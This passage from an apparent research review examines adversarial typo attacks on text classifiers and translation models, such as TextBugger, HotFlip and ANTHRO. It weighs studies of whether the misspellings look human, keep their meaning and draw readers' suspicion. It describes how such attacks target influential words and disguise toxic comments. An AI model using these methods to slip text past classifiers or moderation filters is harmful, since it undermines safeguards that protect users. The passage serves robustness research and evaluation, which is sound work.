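"Inspird" also has a probability of zero, because the d key is below e and MulTypo only replaces a letter with another on the same row. This rule is based on a 1964 finding that sideways errors are more common. For the same reason, a single replacement can't produce "visable" or the two most convincing typos from the Adversarial Typo Attack, "szfe" and "beec". A probability of zero in MulTypo therefore doesn't show that nobody makes the error.

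Some of MulTypo's other settings also fit the evidence loosely. It gives substitutions and deletions equal shares, but substitutions dominated Baba and Suzuki's logs and deletions led in their lists. It makes the last letter the likeliest place for an error, while errors in the lists were concentrated in the middle. It never changes the first letter, where the logs had the most deletions. Its rule for swaps assumes standard ten-finger typing, but Dhakal and colleagues point out that most computer users have no formal training and type with two to ten fingers. MulTypo also covers only physical keyboards, so it leaves out phones and autocorrect.

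To test whether MulTypo's typos look natural to people, at least 15 participants in each language judged 30 sentences containing typos. Half the sentences came from MulTypo, and half from a naive generator that makes the same four edits without considering the keyboard. English participants accepted an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences as natural, compared with 4.8 of the naive generator's. MulTypo scored significantly higher in 11 of 12 languages. In Arabic, the naive generator scored slightly higher, 6.6 to 6.0, but the difference was not significant.

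This is decent evidence that keyboard-based typos match people's idea of a typing error better than random ones do. It is weaker evidence that they match real typing:

- The instructions described natural typos as mistakes people might make on a physical keyboard, and gave the influence of adjacent keys as an example. That is close to a description of how MulTypo works.
- None of the sentences contained genuine human typos, so it's impossible to say how many of those the participants would have rejected.
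- Two-thirds of the sentences had very heavy errors, with a number of typos equal to 40% or 70% of the number of words. Participants found these less natural, whichever generator had made them.
- In Armenian, Bengali and Georgian, more than half the participants were non-native speakers with basic fluency.

The designers also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, and got broadly the same pattern. Gemini received the same instructions, so the similar result doesn't address the first problem.

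### Looking for the misspellings online

A more direct test is to check whether people have written the misspellings that attacks produce. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) ran this test on four attacks, including the paper's own, ANTHRO, which uses only spellings found in existing texts.

ANTHRO's spellings come from 18.3 million texts in nine datasets, including tweets, Wikipedia discussions, search queries, Reddit posts and comments on news sites. Le and colleagues chose datasets with a lot of hate speech and other sensitive material because they expected to find many altered spellings there. They extracted over 600,000 of them, counting different capitalizations separately.

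ANTHRO groups spellings by sound to work out which word each belongs to. It adapts Soundex, a method for indexing surnames, which keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, using the same digit for consonants that sound alike. "Smith" and "Smyth" therefore have the same code. ANTHRO's version can keep more than one opening letter, and it treats a symbol that resembles a letter as that letter. With two opening letters, "dirty" and "dirrrty" both become DI630.

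Words with the same code can still have different meanings, so ANTHRO also limits the edit distance. "Dirrrty" is two insertions away from "dirty", so a search finds it with a limit of two edits but not one. Le and colleagues used a limit of one edit for their attacks. The attack works much like TextBugger, except that it tries the recorded spellings of each word instead of making its own edits. People supplied the spellings, but the search still chooses which word to misspell and how.

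Grouping words by sound captures some human errors better than others. "Republikan" is grouped with "republican", but "moof" wouldn't be grouped with "mood" because the method assigns d and f different digits. It can also treat a different word as a misspelling. The spellings it found for "amazon" include "Amazin", which may well be a clipped form of "amazing".

Le and colleagues generated every misspelling of certain offensive words that each attack could make, then counted how many of them people had used. On Reddit, they tested five words and counted a misspelling only if at least 50 different commenters had used it. On news sites, they tested more than 3,000 words and counted any misspelling that appeared at least once in 34 million comments.

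| Attack | What it draws on | Found on Reddit (five words) | Found in news comments (over 3,000 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Letter edits and lookalike characters | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% (about 11,000 of 152,000) |
| VIPER | Accented letters | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% (25 of about 19,000) |
| DeepWordBug | Lookalike characters | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% (51 of about 19,000) |
| ANTHRO | Spellings collected online | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% (about 16,000 of 29,000) |

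Le and colleagues infer from TextBugger's scores that its texts are unnatural and easy for human reviewers to detect. The figures show a large difference between invented and collected spellings, but they need careful reading.

The news test seems hard to pass even for misspellings that people have written. ANTHRO took all its spellings from existing texts, yet 44% of them didn't appear in the 34 million news comments. TextBugger's 7.1% is therefore less extreme than it looks against 100%, but it's still only about an eighth of ANTHRO's 55.7%. On Reddit, TextBugger's score was more than three-fifths of ANTHRO's.

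ANTHRO also had an advantage because its sources were the same kind of writing as the test used. They included about two million Reddit texts and 12.7 million news comments. Elsewhere in the paper, Le and colleagues mention a collection of 34 million news comments that didn't overlap with those sources. If they used that collection for this test, the test comments were not among ANTHRO's sources.

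The Reddit percentages are based on only five words. VIPER and DeepWordBug each produced 31 misspellings of them, about one per letter, so a single extra match would have added about three percentage points. Each misspelling also had many more chances to appear on Reddit, where the collection had over five billion comments, roughly 150 times the number of items in the news collection. The gap between TextBugger's 51.6% and 7.1% may therefore reflect the choice of words and the size of the collections.

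DeepWordBug's zero applies to the version Le and colleagues describe, which uses lookalike characters. Gao and colleagues' original makes random letter edits instead. Deleting a letter or swapping two would surely have matched some human misspellings, as many of TextBugger's edits did.

Finding a string in a comment doesn't show what its writer meant, either. Le and colleagues report that TextBugger turned "garbage" into "garage" and "dumb" into "dub". Both results are common words, so they'd appear in any large collection of comments even if nobody had misspelled "garbage" or "dumb". One of the five Reddit words becomes "duck" when one letter is replaced with its neighbour on the keyboard. Such coincidences would raise TextBugger's score, and the paper describes no check for them.

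The biggest problem with a comparison to typing errors is that people often misspell offensive words on purpose. Le and colleagues' examples of human spellings include "democRATs", which puts an insult in capitals, and "diiirty", which repeats a letter. In *CRYPTEXT*, Le, Yiran and colleagues (2023) built a searchable database from the same kind of material, with over two million human-written spellings sorted into more than 400,000 sounds. They say these alterations are often deliberate. The database also contains correctly spelled words, and it doesn't mark which misspellings are accidental.

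The attestation test shows that people have written about half of TextBugger's misspellings of five popular insults. It doesn't show that they wrote them by accident, or that the share would be similar for words like "mood" and "inspire", which people have little reason to disguise. A test on ordinary words might give lower scores, because people would have written fewer deliberate misspellings to match. But those words would also be more common in general writing, so accidental misspellings would have more chances to match.

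### Scoring a typo by its probability

Sperduti and Moreo argue that there is no clear boundary between natural and synthetic misspellings, since any misspelling a program generates could plausibly occur naturally. But that standard doesn't distinguish a typo that people make every day from one that somebody makes once in a decade. The attestation test has a similar weakness, because it counts a spelling that appears once in the news comments the same as one that appears 10,000 times.

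The noisy channel measure introduced earlier, $P(x \mid w)$, would avoid this by giving each misspelling a probability. For a text with intended words $w_1,\dots,w_n$ that comes out as $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and assuming that errors in different words are independent, the probability of the whole text is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid w_i)$$

This would penalize attacks that need several typos. If each of three misspellings has a probability of one in 1,000, the chance of all three is one in a billion, assuming they are independent. The true figure would probably be somewhat higher, since tired or hurried typists make errors in clusters, but all three together would still be far less likely than any one of them. An edit budget doesn't capture this, because it counts three common typos the same as three bizarre ones.

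None of the attacks or studies described so far scores adversarial typos by their probability under a model of human error. A 2021 survey by Roth and colleagues places TextBugger among attacks that imitate human mistakes, and HotFlip and DeepWordBug among attacks that allow any replacement. The constraints in the survey include readability, meaning and edit distance, but not the probability that a person would make the edit, though later work may have used it.

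Some of the necessary data has existed for decades. Grudin (1983) compiled tables of which letters typists hit in place of which others, one from expert typists and one from about 70 high school beginners. With these tables, an adversarial typo could be scored separately for experts and beginners. But Grudin warns that recording only the intended key and the key struck loses important context. Such a table would list "puclic" as c typed for b, without showing that a c comes later in the word.

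## Do readers still get the meaning?

An adversarial typo reveals a fault in a model only if the right answer stays the same after the edit. If "mooP" left readers unsure what the Soweto item was about, it would be unfair to count the classifier's changed answer as an error.

Ebrahimi and colleagues had crowd workers sort 600 news items, 150 on each of the classifier's four topics (World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology). The classifier had labelled all of them correctly. HotFlip then edited half of them, and the classifier mislabelled every edited item. At least three workers labelled each item. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the edited ones, a drop of 1.78 percentage points.

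Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude in their paper that such edits "rarely alter the meaning of a sentence". On a poster about the same work, they claim only that the edits are much more likely to preserve meaning than to alter it. The workers only picked a topic, so their answers don't establish even this weaker claim.

### Keeping the label

Identifying a text's topic requires much less than understanding the text. The Soweto item would still be World news if "optimism" were replaced with "pessimism". A worker could also skip "mooP", because "South Africa" and "township" already indicate the topic. The clean and edited halves contained different items, so some of the small gap could come from differences between those items.

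Li and colleagues ran a similar test of TextBugger with labels that depend more on what the writer said. They took 500 unedited and 500 edited texts from film reviews and Wikipedia comments. Every edited text had fooled its target classifier. The researchers asked 297 crowd workers whether each review was positive or negative, or whether each comment was toxic. In 3,177 valid answers, workers gave the right label to 95.5% of the unedited texts and the original label to 94.9% of the edited ones. Nearly all the mistakes in both groups involved a few ambiguously worded texts.

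This is somewhat better evidence than the news test, because TextBugger targets the words that express the opinion. A worker who couldn't make out "aw ful" or "clichs" would have missed part of the reviewer's opinion. But texts in the toxicity dataset averaged 55 words, and a typical attack changed about six of them, so workers still had plenty of text to judge by. Some of the edits also replaced whole words, and Li and colleagues don't give separate results for misspellings.

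The result also depends on how heavy the edits are. *ReinforceBug* (2021), a paper on a rival attack, reports that TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average in its tests. TextBugger also altered 97.67% of the web addresses in a set of Twitter posts. Readers may understand that they should follow a link, but a misspelled address won't take them to the right page.

### Restoring the sentence

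A stricter test is to have readers write out the original text. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) used this test on text altered by VIPER, which randomly replaces letters with similar-looking characters. Six university employees and students, all native or near-native English speakers, restored between 60 and 120 sentences per condition. The error rate was the edit distance between their version and the original, divided by the length of the longer one.

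When VIPER only added accents, readers did almost equally well whether it changed 40% or 80% of the letters. They restored 75% of these sentences perfectly, compared with 72.5% of the clean ones, where they also made copying errors such as typing the wrong kind of quotation mark. With less obvious lookalikes, readers made more errors as VIPER changed more characters, but even at 80% they recovered at least 93% of the characters on average.

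That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if the errors were spread evenly, a five-letter word would come through intact with a probability of only $0.93^5\approx 0.70$. The errors probably cluster in words that readers can't make out, which would leave more words intact but the rest badly wrong. VIPER is also a poor guide to typos, because an accented c still looks like a c, whereas the P in "mooP" looks nothing like a d.

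In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) meant their wider set of attacks, called Zéroe, to be readable for humans. They didn't test the attacks on readers, and for most of them relied on earlier research or common practice instead. The table gives their reasons for five of the attacks, using the example sentence "A man is driving a car".

| Attack | Example | Reason to expect that people can read it |
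|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the inner letters | A man is drnviig a car | Reading research on jumbled words |
| Remove the vowels | A mn is drvng a cr | Common in text messages and on social media |
| Cut the last letter | A man is drivin a car | People can predict a word's ending from its beginning |
| Join words together | Aman isdriving a car | Infants learn to divide unbroken input into words |
| Shuffle all the letters | A amn is ginvdir a acr | None; included for completeness |

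Some of these reasons are thin. Infants find words in speech, for example, which isn't the same as finding them in print.

*BERT-Defense* (Keller, Mackensen and Eger, 2021) supplied the missing reader test, using slightly modified versions of the phonetic and visual attacks. The test used 40 sentences for each of nine attack settings, plus 40 clean sentences. The researchers showed 27 crowd workers three worked examples, then had four of them restore each sentence. The workers struggled with fully shuffled words, as Eger and Benz had expected, and made quite a few copying mistakes on clean text. Overall, they did about as well as the best version of the paper's own correction program. People can therefore still make errors when reading text that is "readable for humans".

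### What reading research supports

Ebrahimi and colleagues cite Graham Rawlinson's 1976 thesis, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*, to support their claim that readers can keep or infer the meaning after a few character changes. Eger and Benz cite a 2006 study by Rayner, White and colleagues for their inner-letter shuffle. That study's title includes the phrase "There is a cost".

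Rayner and colleagues recorded people's eye movements as they read sentences such as "The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help". According to *Reading without spaces*, a later study of letter order, people read the jumbled sentences fairly fluently, but their eyes rested longer on words and more often landed on the same word again or went back to earlier text.

Tests that score only the final answer don't measure how much typos slow readers down. Keller and colleagues' workers spent about 44 seconds on each sentence, including the typing, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well someone skimming a message would understand it.

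All four misspellings in the example sentence swap neighbouring letters inside a familiar word, whereas most of HotFlip's edits put in a new letter. To readers, a swap apparently leaves a string closer to the original word than a replacement does. In Mirault and Grainger's *Single Word Reading in the Real World* (2021), people in a simulated car decided whether road signs showed real words. They found "Hihgway", which swaps two letters of "highway", harder to reject than "Hifpway", which replaces the same two letters. HotFlip's published substitutions replace only one letter per word, so the difference may be smaller for them, but findings about swaps still don't apply to them directly.

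The research supports the claim that people can usually follow a sentence when the inner letters of some familiar words are out of order, if they read a little more slowly. It doesn't show that they can cope with letters that don't belong in the word, missing first letters, or misspellings that a search algorithm has placed in the most important words.

### Errors that readers can't see

Readers can repair "probelm" because it isn't a word and it closely resembles one that fits. They may not notice an error that produces another real word, such as TextBugger's "garage" for "garbage" or "dub" for "dumb". In a record review, "this album is garage" and "this album is dub" both make sense, since garage and dub are kinds of music. A classifier that stops labeling the review negative is then correct, yet the attack counts as a success.

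HotFlip's vocabulary rule should prevent it from changing one real word into another, but Ebrahimi and colleagues' examples include "hips" for "ships". Either the word list lacked "hips" or they didn't apply the rule to that example. One of Zéroe's attacks uses human misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. Keller and colleagues show this attack changing "A man is driving a car" to "A wan his driving as car", in which every word is real.

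Negations are especially easy to break. Changing one letter turns "the water is not safe" into "the water is now safe". Pruthi and colleagues' attack can't do this because it skips short words, but Charmer can. Dropping the first letter of "atypical" also reverses its meaning. In one of Keller and colleagues' examples, two attacks in a row broke the "don't" in "you don't need to have taken classes" into "do" and a meaningless fragment. None of the reader tests gives separate results for negations, so it's unclear how often people recover them.

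Numbers are worse still, because almost any string of digits is a valid number. Eger and colleagues found that readers had particular trouble recovering them. In one of their sentences, a shutdown affects 3,000 workers and cuts output by about 4,320 cars. A reader can work out a garbled "workers" from the rest of the sentence, but not the number of cars. Unfamiliar names have the same problem, since a reader who has never heard of a Ms Hansen won't know that "Hanson" is wrong.

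Banning typos that form real words doesn't protect numbers or names, because most large numbers and rare surnames won't be on the word list. A topic test wouldn't catch a changed number either, because a story about car production is Business news whatever the figure is.

### Several edits at once

Meaning also suffers as edits add up. Suppose readers recover each misspelled word with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The probability that they recover all $k$ of them is

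$$P(\text{all recovered})=0.95^{k}$$

This gives 95% for one misspelling, 74% for six and 36% for 20. The real decline may be steeper, because each misspelling also removes context that readers need to work out the others. The decline would hardly show in a test where readers only label the text, since they need only a few intact words to choose a label.

Keller and colleagues give an example from their heaviest setting, which attacks each sentence twice. A headline beginning "china gives us regulators access" became "hainc geive us regulafors essacf", and a worker restored it as "hain gives us regulators escape", losing the country and changing "access" to "escape". Keller and colleagues observe that people's failed restorations tended to be grammatical sentences that had little in common with the original. Readers who make such errors may well believe they have understood the text.

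### Weighing lost meaning against damage

If an edit can remove some meaning and still expose a fault, it makes sense to compare the loss of meaning with the fault. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) propose a way to do this for machine translation in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They point out that an attack could otherwise be counted as successful for changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", even though the translation ought to change too.

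Let $x$ be the original sentence, $\hat{x}$ the edited one, and $y$ a human translation of the original. The model translates the two sentences as $y_M$ and $\hat{y}_M$. A similarity score $s$ runs from 0 to 1. The damage to the output is the share of its similarity to the human translation that the edit destroys, or zero if the similarity doesn't fall:

$$d_{\mathrm{tgt}}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{s_{\mathrm{tgt}}(y,y_M)-s_{\mathrm{tgt}}(y,\hat{y}_M)}{s_{\mathrm{tgt}}(y,y_M)}\right)$$

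The attack's success is the similarity that the source keeps plus the damage to the output:

$$\mathcal{S}=s_{\mathrm{src}}(x,\hat{x})+d_{\mathrm{tgt}}$$

An attack succeeds if $\mathcal{S}>1$, which means the translation lost more than the source did. An edit that keeps 90% of the source and destroys 30% of the translation scores 1.2. If it kept only 60% of the source, it would score 0.9 and fail.

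Michel and colleagues tested three attacks on an older, word-based model that translated French into English. Each attack changed up to three words. The first could use any replacement word, while the second had to choose from the ten words that the model represented most similarly to the original. The third swapped inner letters to make a non-word, or repeated the last letter if no swap produced one.

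| Attack | Source similarity | Damage to output | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Similar word | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Letter swap | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

Letter swaps were the only attack that consistently scored above 1 across models and languages. This supports the view that misspellings can harm a model more than the text, but the result depends on which similarity score is used. Michel and colleagues used chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters two sentences share. They acknowledge that it may favour letter swaps, because a swap leaves most of a sentence's characters in place. METEOR, which compares words and accounts for synonyms, scored the similar-word attack as closer to the source in Czech and German, but not in French.

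To check the scores against human judgment, they also had raters compare 900 pairs of original and edited French sentences on a scale from 0 (completely different meaning) to 5 (same meaning in well-formed language). The correlation between chrF and the ratings was 0.606 for similar-word edits but only 0.383 for letter swaps. For swaps, the correlation was 0.319 for METEOR and 0.274 for BLEU, which counts exact word matches. Even chrF therefore accounted for only about 15% of the variation in ratings of the swapped sentences (0.383 squared).

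One published example shows how chrF can go wrong. The attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" ("This was in July 1969") to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which a French reader would probably understand at once. Its source similarity is only 0.54, because the two swaps break up many of the letter sequences in such a short sentence. The model translated the altered sentence as "This is. in 1969", losing the month. The damage score is still zero, because the human translation also begins "This is", so the broken translation matches it at least as well as the model's original translation did. With these two scores, the attack counts as a failure under the formula.

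Similarity scores can also stay high when the meaning changes. "The result was typical" shares nearly all its letters with "the result was atypical". The vector similarity TextBugger uses has a related weakness, because it describes a whole text at once. Li and colleagues found that it didn't fall in longer documents even when the attack changed more words, which they attributed to the small proportion of words affected. But replacing a single "not" with "now" affects an even smaller proportion of a long document and can reverse its point.

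## Do readers take adversarial typos for human slips?

A reader may understand "mooP" and still doubt that a person typed it. Tonni and colleagues measured this suspicion by asking crowd workers to rate short film reviews on a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the review with no computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it), with 3 meaning uncertain.

The workers rated 603 original reviews and four altered versions of each. One version had adversarial typos from Pruthi and colleagues' attack. The other three came from attacks that replace whole words. Alzantot and TextFooler look for synonyms, while BAE uses BERT to suggest words that fit the context.

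| Version | Mean score | Rated human (1 or 2) | Rated altered (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 76% | 17% |
| Pruthi (character edits) | 2.55 | 60% | 30% |
| Alzantot (word replacements) | 2.23 | 71% | 21% |
| TextFooler (word replacements) | 2.24 | 69% | 21% |
| BAE (word replacements) | 2.68 | 55% | 35% |

Workers judged most of the reviews with adversarial typos to be human-written, but suspected them almost twice as often as the originals. The difference in mean scores was statistically significant. For the Alzantot and TextFooler reviews, the difference from the originals fell just short of significance, so misspelled words drew more suspicion than most replaced words.

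On average, readers rated TextFooler's changes as less suspicious than those made by Pruthi and colleagues' attack. This is surprising because, in one review, TextFooler changed "american teen comedies" to "usa childish comedies", while the other attack only changed "graced" to "gaced". Tonni and colleagues consider the TextFooler version of that review much more suspicious.

### What the raters knew

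The instructions may explain part of this. Workers had read there that an algorithm had changed "characters, words, etc." in some of the texts to fool another computer system. A worker who then saw "gaced" had a reason to blame the algorithm, which someone browsing a review site would not have.

Tonni and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the ratings, and gave it some scored examples. One was a review saying a film "may wok as a jaunt down memory lane". They scored it 4, "possibly altered", but noted that the missing r could also be a human error. The misspelling itself gives no reason to think a computer made it rather than a typist.

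In a second survey of 750 sentences, the instructions added that altered texts outnumbered originals. The mean score for originals rose from 2.05 to 2.42, while the mean for reviews with typos rose only from 2.55 to 2.70, so the gap between them shrank from 0.50 to 0.28. Tonni and colleagues point out that the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. The change in the gap could be chance, since the second survey had only about 150 ratings per version, but it's a reason not to treat the size of the gap as fixed.

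### How heavily the attack edited

The attack could edit up to half the words in a review. The reviews averaged 21 words, so some could have had ten typos, which hardly anyone would leave in by accident. Most probably had far fewer, since the average word overlap between the misspelled reviews and their originals was 0.941, where 1 means identical, or roughly one changed word in 21. Tonni and colleagues don't break the ratings down by number of typos, so a few heavily edited reviews may account for much of the suspicion.

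The ratings are also noisy. Most reviews had only one rater. Among the 63 misspelled reviews with three raters, all three agreed completely on just seven, compared with 13 of the 63 matching originals. A single rating is therefore weak evidence about a single typo, though averages over 603 reviews are much steadier.

Some of the suspicion was unrelated to the edits. Tonni and colleagues trained models to predict the ratings. A model trained only on unedited reviews did fairly well on the misspelled ones, with a correlation of 0.43, while one trained on the misspelled reviews had a correlation of only 0.05. With 63 test reviews, neither figure is precise, but they suggest that workers often reacted to the critic's own writing style. In data from Morris and colleagues, five of ten judges thought a computer had altered an untouched review about a "formula family tearjerker".

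Automatic similarity scores did not help predict readers' suspicion. The correlations between 11 such scores and the ratings ranged from −0.14 to 0.02. An attack with very high similarity to the original text on these measures can therefore still look odd to a reader.

### Two effects in one number

Comparing misspelled reviews with clean ones mixes two effects. Any typo might make a reader suspicious, especially one who expects alterations, and an adversarial typo might look stranger than an ordinary one. Let $S$ be the share of texts that readers suspect. Then

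$$S_{\text{adv}}-S_{\text{clean}}=(S_{\text{adv}}-S_{\text{human}})+(S_{\text{human}}-S_{\text{clean}})$$

where $S_{\text{human}}$ is the share they would suspect if the texts contained the same number of genuine human typos. Only the first bracket measures whether adversarial typos look different from human slips.

In Tonni and colleagues' study, the left side is 30% minus 17%, or 13 percentage points. The study included no reviews with human typos, so we can't tell how much of that difference came from the search's choice of typos. If workers would also have suspected 30% of reviews with ordinary typos, the adversarial typos were as convincing as real ones. If they would have suspected only 17%, the whole difference came from the search's choices.

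The result also comes from only one, fairly mild attack, which is designed to leave a word's first and last letters unchanged. HotFlip's capitals and punctuation marks in the middle of words would probably have looked stranger to readers.

### Choosing between two misspellings

Le and colleagues asked judges which of two misspelled versions of a comment a human was more likely to have written. They started with 200 toxic comments and kept those for which both ANTHRO, their attack built from spellings found online, and TextBugger had fooled BERT. Judges saw the original comment with both altered versions and could also answer "Cannot decide". In one pair, "He is a CHEATER" became "He is a CHETAER" and "He is a CHETER".

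Crowd workers chose ANTHRO's version 71% of the time, and professional annotators 70%. Le and colleagues call this a 40% advantage because 70% is 40% more than the 50% expected by chance. The published test statistics suggest that each group made only about 50 choices, so either percentage could easily be off by ten points, though both are significantly above 50%.

The judges' reasons are more informative than the percentages. The table gives some of the examples that Le and colleagues list.

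| Reason | ANTHRO's spelling looked human | TextBugger's did not |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like a genuine typo | stuupid | sutpid |
| Easy to make out | faiilure | faioure |
| Keeps the meaning | dummb | dub |
| More results in an online search | kiills | klils |
| Familiar from personal experience | gaarbage, ign0rant | garage, ignorajt |

Several of the rejected spellings are easy slips. "Sutpid" swaps two letters typed by different hands, the kind of swap that the keyboard-based typo generator MulTypo allows. "Faioure" and "ignorajt" each replace a letter with the one just above it on the keyboard: o for l, and j for n. But the judges preferred spellings such as "ign0rant", where a zero replaces the o, a substitution people often use to disguise a word.

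A plausible misspelling can still look wrong to readers. Some judges said they relied on what they had seen in Reddit and YouTube comments, or searched Reddit to see how often people used a spelling. Comments mostly show errors that writers failed to fix or made on purpose, so a slip that typists often make but usually correct might look strange to readers. That would explain how judges saw "sutpid", though Le and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

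The comparison is only relative, so a judge who picks "faiilure" over "faioure" may think that both came from a computer, or that neither did. The judges also had the original, so they knew the intended word, and the crowd workers had to spend at least 30 seconds on each question. Someone scrolling through comments doesn't have the original and usually won't spend that long.

Le and colleagues also tested a combined attack that could use spellings from both ANTHRO and TextBugger. Judges preferred its texts to TextBugger's about as often as they had preferred ANTHRO's. Crowd workers did so 70% of the time and professionals 73%. Le and colleagues infer that a few human-looking misspellings are enough to make a whole sentence seem human. If that's right, an odd typo would attract less suspicion among familiar ones than by itself. But the combined attack may have used mostly ANTHRO's spellings,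 which would produce the same result.

### Noticing a typo at all

Readers can't be suspicious of a typo they don't notice. Sun and colleagues gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot typos in 100 film-review sentences. They placed keyboard-based typos in the words that most influenced BERT's output, in the words that influenced it least, or in random words. The table shows the average number of sentences, out of 100, in which people spotted a typo.

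| Typos allowed per sentence | Random words | Least influential words | Most influential words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 33.4 | 28.7 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 39.9 | 33.4 | 25.1 |
| 4 | 44.2 | 38.7 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 45.6 | 41.3 | 18.8 |

People looking for typos missed at least four-fifths of the sentences that contained a single typo, but they had only three seconds to read each one. To read a 21-word review in that time, they would have to read 420 words a minute, which is faster than most people read.

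With one typo, the difference between 15.9 and 20.0 is too small to mean much. The count for influential words rose to 25.1 with three typos and fell to 18.8 with five, although extra typos shouldn't make a sentence look cleaner. This suggests that chance alone can move a count by several sentences.

With five typos, the difference is much larger, 18.8 compared with 45.6. Part of it may come from how the search works rather than from readers. The search stops as soon as BERT gives a wrong answer, and it can edit the same word more than once. So some sentences that were allowed up to five typos in influential words may have contained only one misspelled word, while random typos would usually be spread over several.

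### Why "ut" stands out

Sun and colleagues give the example "ut's a charming and often affecting journey", in which "ut" replaces "it". The typo didn't change BERT's answer, but they say it looks strange to humans. They suggest this may be because the least influential words are often very common ones, such as "the" and "it", which people know so well that they notice when something is wrong.

Word length probably matters too. Changing "it" to "ut" alters half the word, and "ut" could also be a slip for "at", "but" or "up". "Inspird" is still mostly "inspire", and its first letters point to the right word.

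But the counts don't support familiarity as the whole explanation. If typos in words like "it" were especially eye-catching, people should have spotted more of them than typos in random words. With one typo, people spotted nearly equal numbers of each, and with more than one, they spotted the typos in random words more often. Many of the random words are also common, which could hide a small effect.

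Noticing "ut" is also different from suspecting a computer. The u key is next to i, so most readers who notice it will probably blame the typist. If typos raise suspicion only when readers notice them, then

$$P(\text{suspicion due to the typo})=P(\text{noticed})\times P(\text{suspicion}\mid\text{noticed})$$

Sun and colleagues measured only the first factor, and under time pressure. Tonni and colleagues' workers had far more time, since their pay assumed about a minute per text. These workers were more suspicious of misspelled reviews, but the difference would probably be smaller among people who are skimming.

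Of these studies, Sun and colleagues' comes closest to isolating the effect of the search on readers. All three groups of sentences had the same kinds of keyboard typos, and the search mainly affected which words contained them. But a program made the typos in every group. Sun and colleagues also report no counts for clean sentences, so it's unknown how often people reported typos that weren't there.

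### Why word replacements are a poor guide

The largest study of whether readers suspect that text has been altered did not test typos. Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 people about film and service reviews that nine word-replacement attacks had altered. In the part of the survey on suspicion, each participant judged five altered reviews and five originals, one at a time. Participants thought a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the originals.

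This doesn't establish that people see through adversarial text in general, because the questionnaire defined a computer-altered text as one in which a program had replaced "some words with others". A participant who had read that definition and then saw "gaced" would have had little reason to call it computer-altered, since misspelling a word isn't replacing it with another.

Dyrmishi and colleagues left out character attacks, arguing that humans detect them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them. They didn't test either claim. Sun and colleagues' readers missed most single typos, which partly contradicts the first. Readers may also notice a typo and still take it for a human slip.

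Word replacements and typos also go wrong in different ways. A poor synonym can turn a sentence into nonsense while every word in it is correctly spelled, which is an unusual thing for a person to do by accident. Participants' suspicion of the altered reviews rose steeply as the meaning became less clear:

| Clarity of the altered review | Suspected of computer alteration |
|---|---|
| Not clear | 86.8% |
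| Barely clear | 75.7% |
| Almost clear | 56.7% |
| Very clear | 25.5% |

The last figure is close to the 21.43% for originals. If the same relationship held for typos, readers would be little suspicious of a misspelling they could easily correct. Tonni and colleagues' ratings suggest otherwise, because raters were more suspicious of "gaced" and similar edits than of two of the three word-replacement attacks.

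Suspicion of the same attack varies greatly between studies. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants suspected 61.5% of the reviews altered by TextFooler, while Tonni and colleagues' workers gave only 21% a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Dyrmishi and colleagues offered a choice between "written by a human" and "computer-altered", whereas the scale let workers express mild doubt with a 2. If every score above 1 counts as suspicion, the TextFooler figure rises to 65%, but workers then also suspected 61% of the originals. The percentages are therefore only useful for comparisons within a study.

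Grammar errors may have made participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study more suspicious of a text, although the researchers report the opposite. They write that participants saw errors more often in texts they took for human, which would suggest that mistakes make a text look more authentic and so help adversarial typos. But the questionnaire asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so a "yes" meant that the participant saw no errors. The published results list 44.6% suspicion under "yes" and 73.0% under "no". If those labels are the participants' answers, suspicion was higher when participants saw errors.

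The figures for individual attacks fit this second reading. BERTAttack has the lowest score for errors when participants saw its texts alone, but the highest for errors added when they also saw the originals. CLARE, another word-replacement attack, shows nearly the opposite pattern. Reversed labels would explain both patterns, though the two questions used different texts.

Later work hasn't shown whether readers take adversarial typos for human slips. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, used only TextFooler. Judges saw each altered review next to the original, with the changed words in colour, and rated how close the two were. This is a useful test of how much an attack distorts a text, but not of whether someone who sees only the altered version would find it suspicious.

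### The missing comparison

None of the five reader studies made the comparison needed to find out whether adversarial typos pass for human slips. That would require mixing the two at the same density and seeing whether readers can tell them apart. Density matters because participants in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* found sentences less natural the more typos they contained.

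| Study | What readers judged | Genuine human typos at the same density? |
|---|---|---|
| Tonni and colleagues | Adversarial typos, word replacements and original reviews | No |
| Le and colleagues | Two adversarial versions of a comment | No; one attack used human spellings, but a search placed them |
| Sun and colleagues | Keyboard typos in influential, uninfluential and random words | No |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Word replacements and original reviews | No |
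| *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* | Two kinds of random typo | No |

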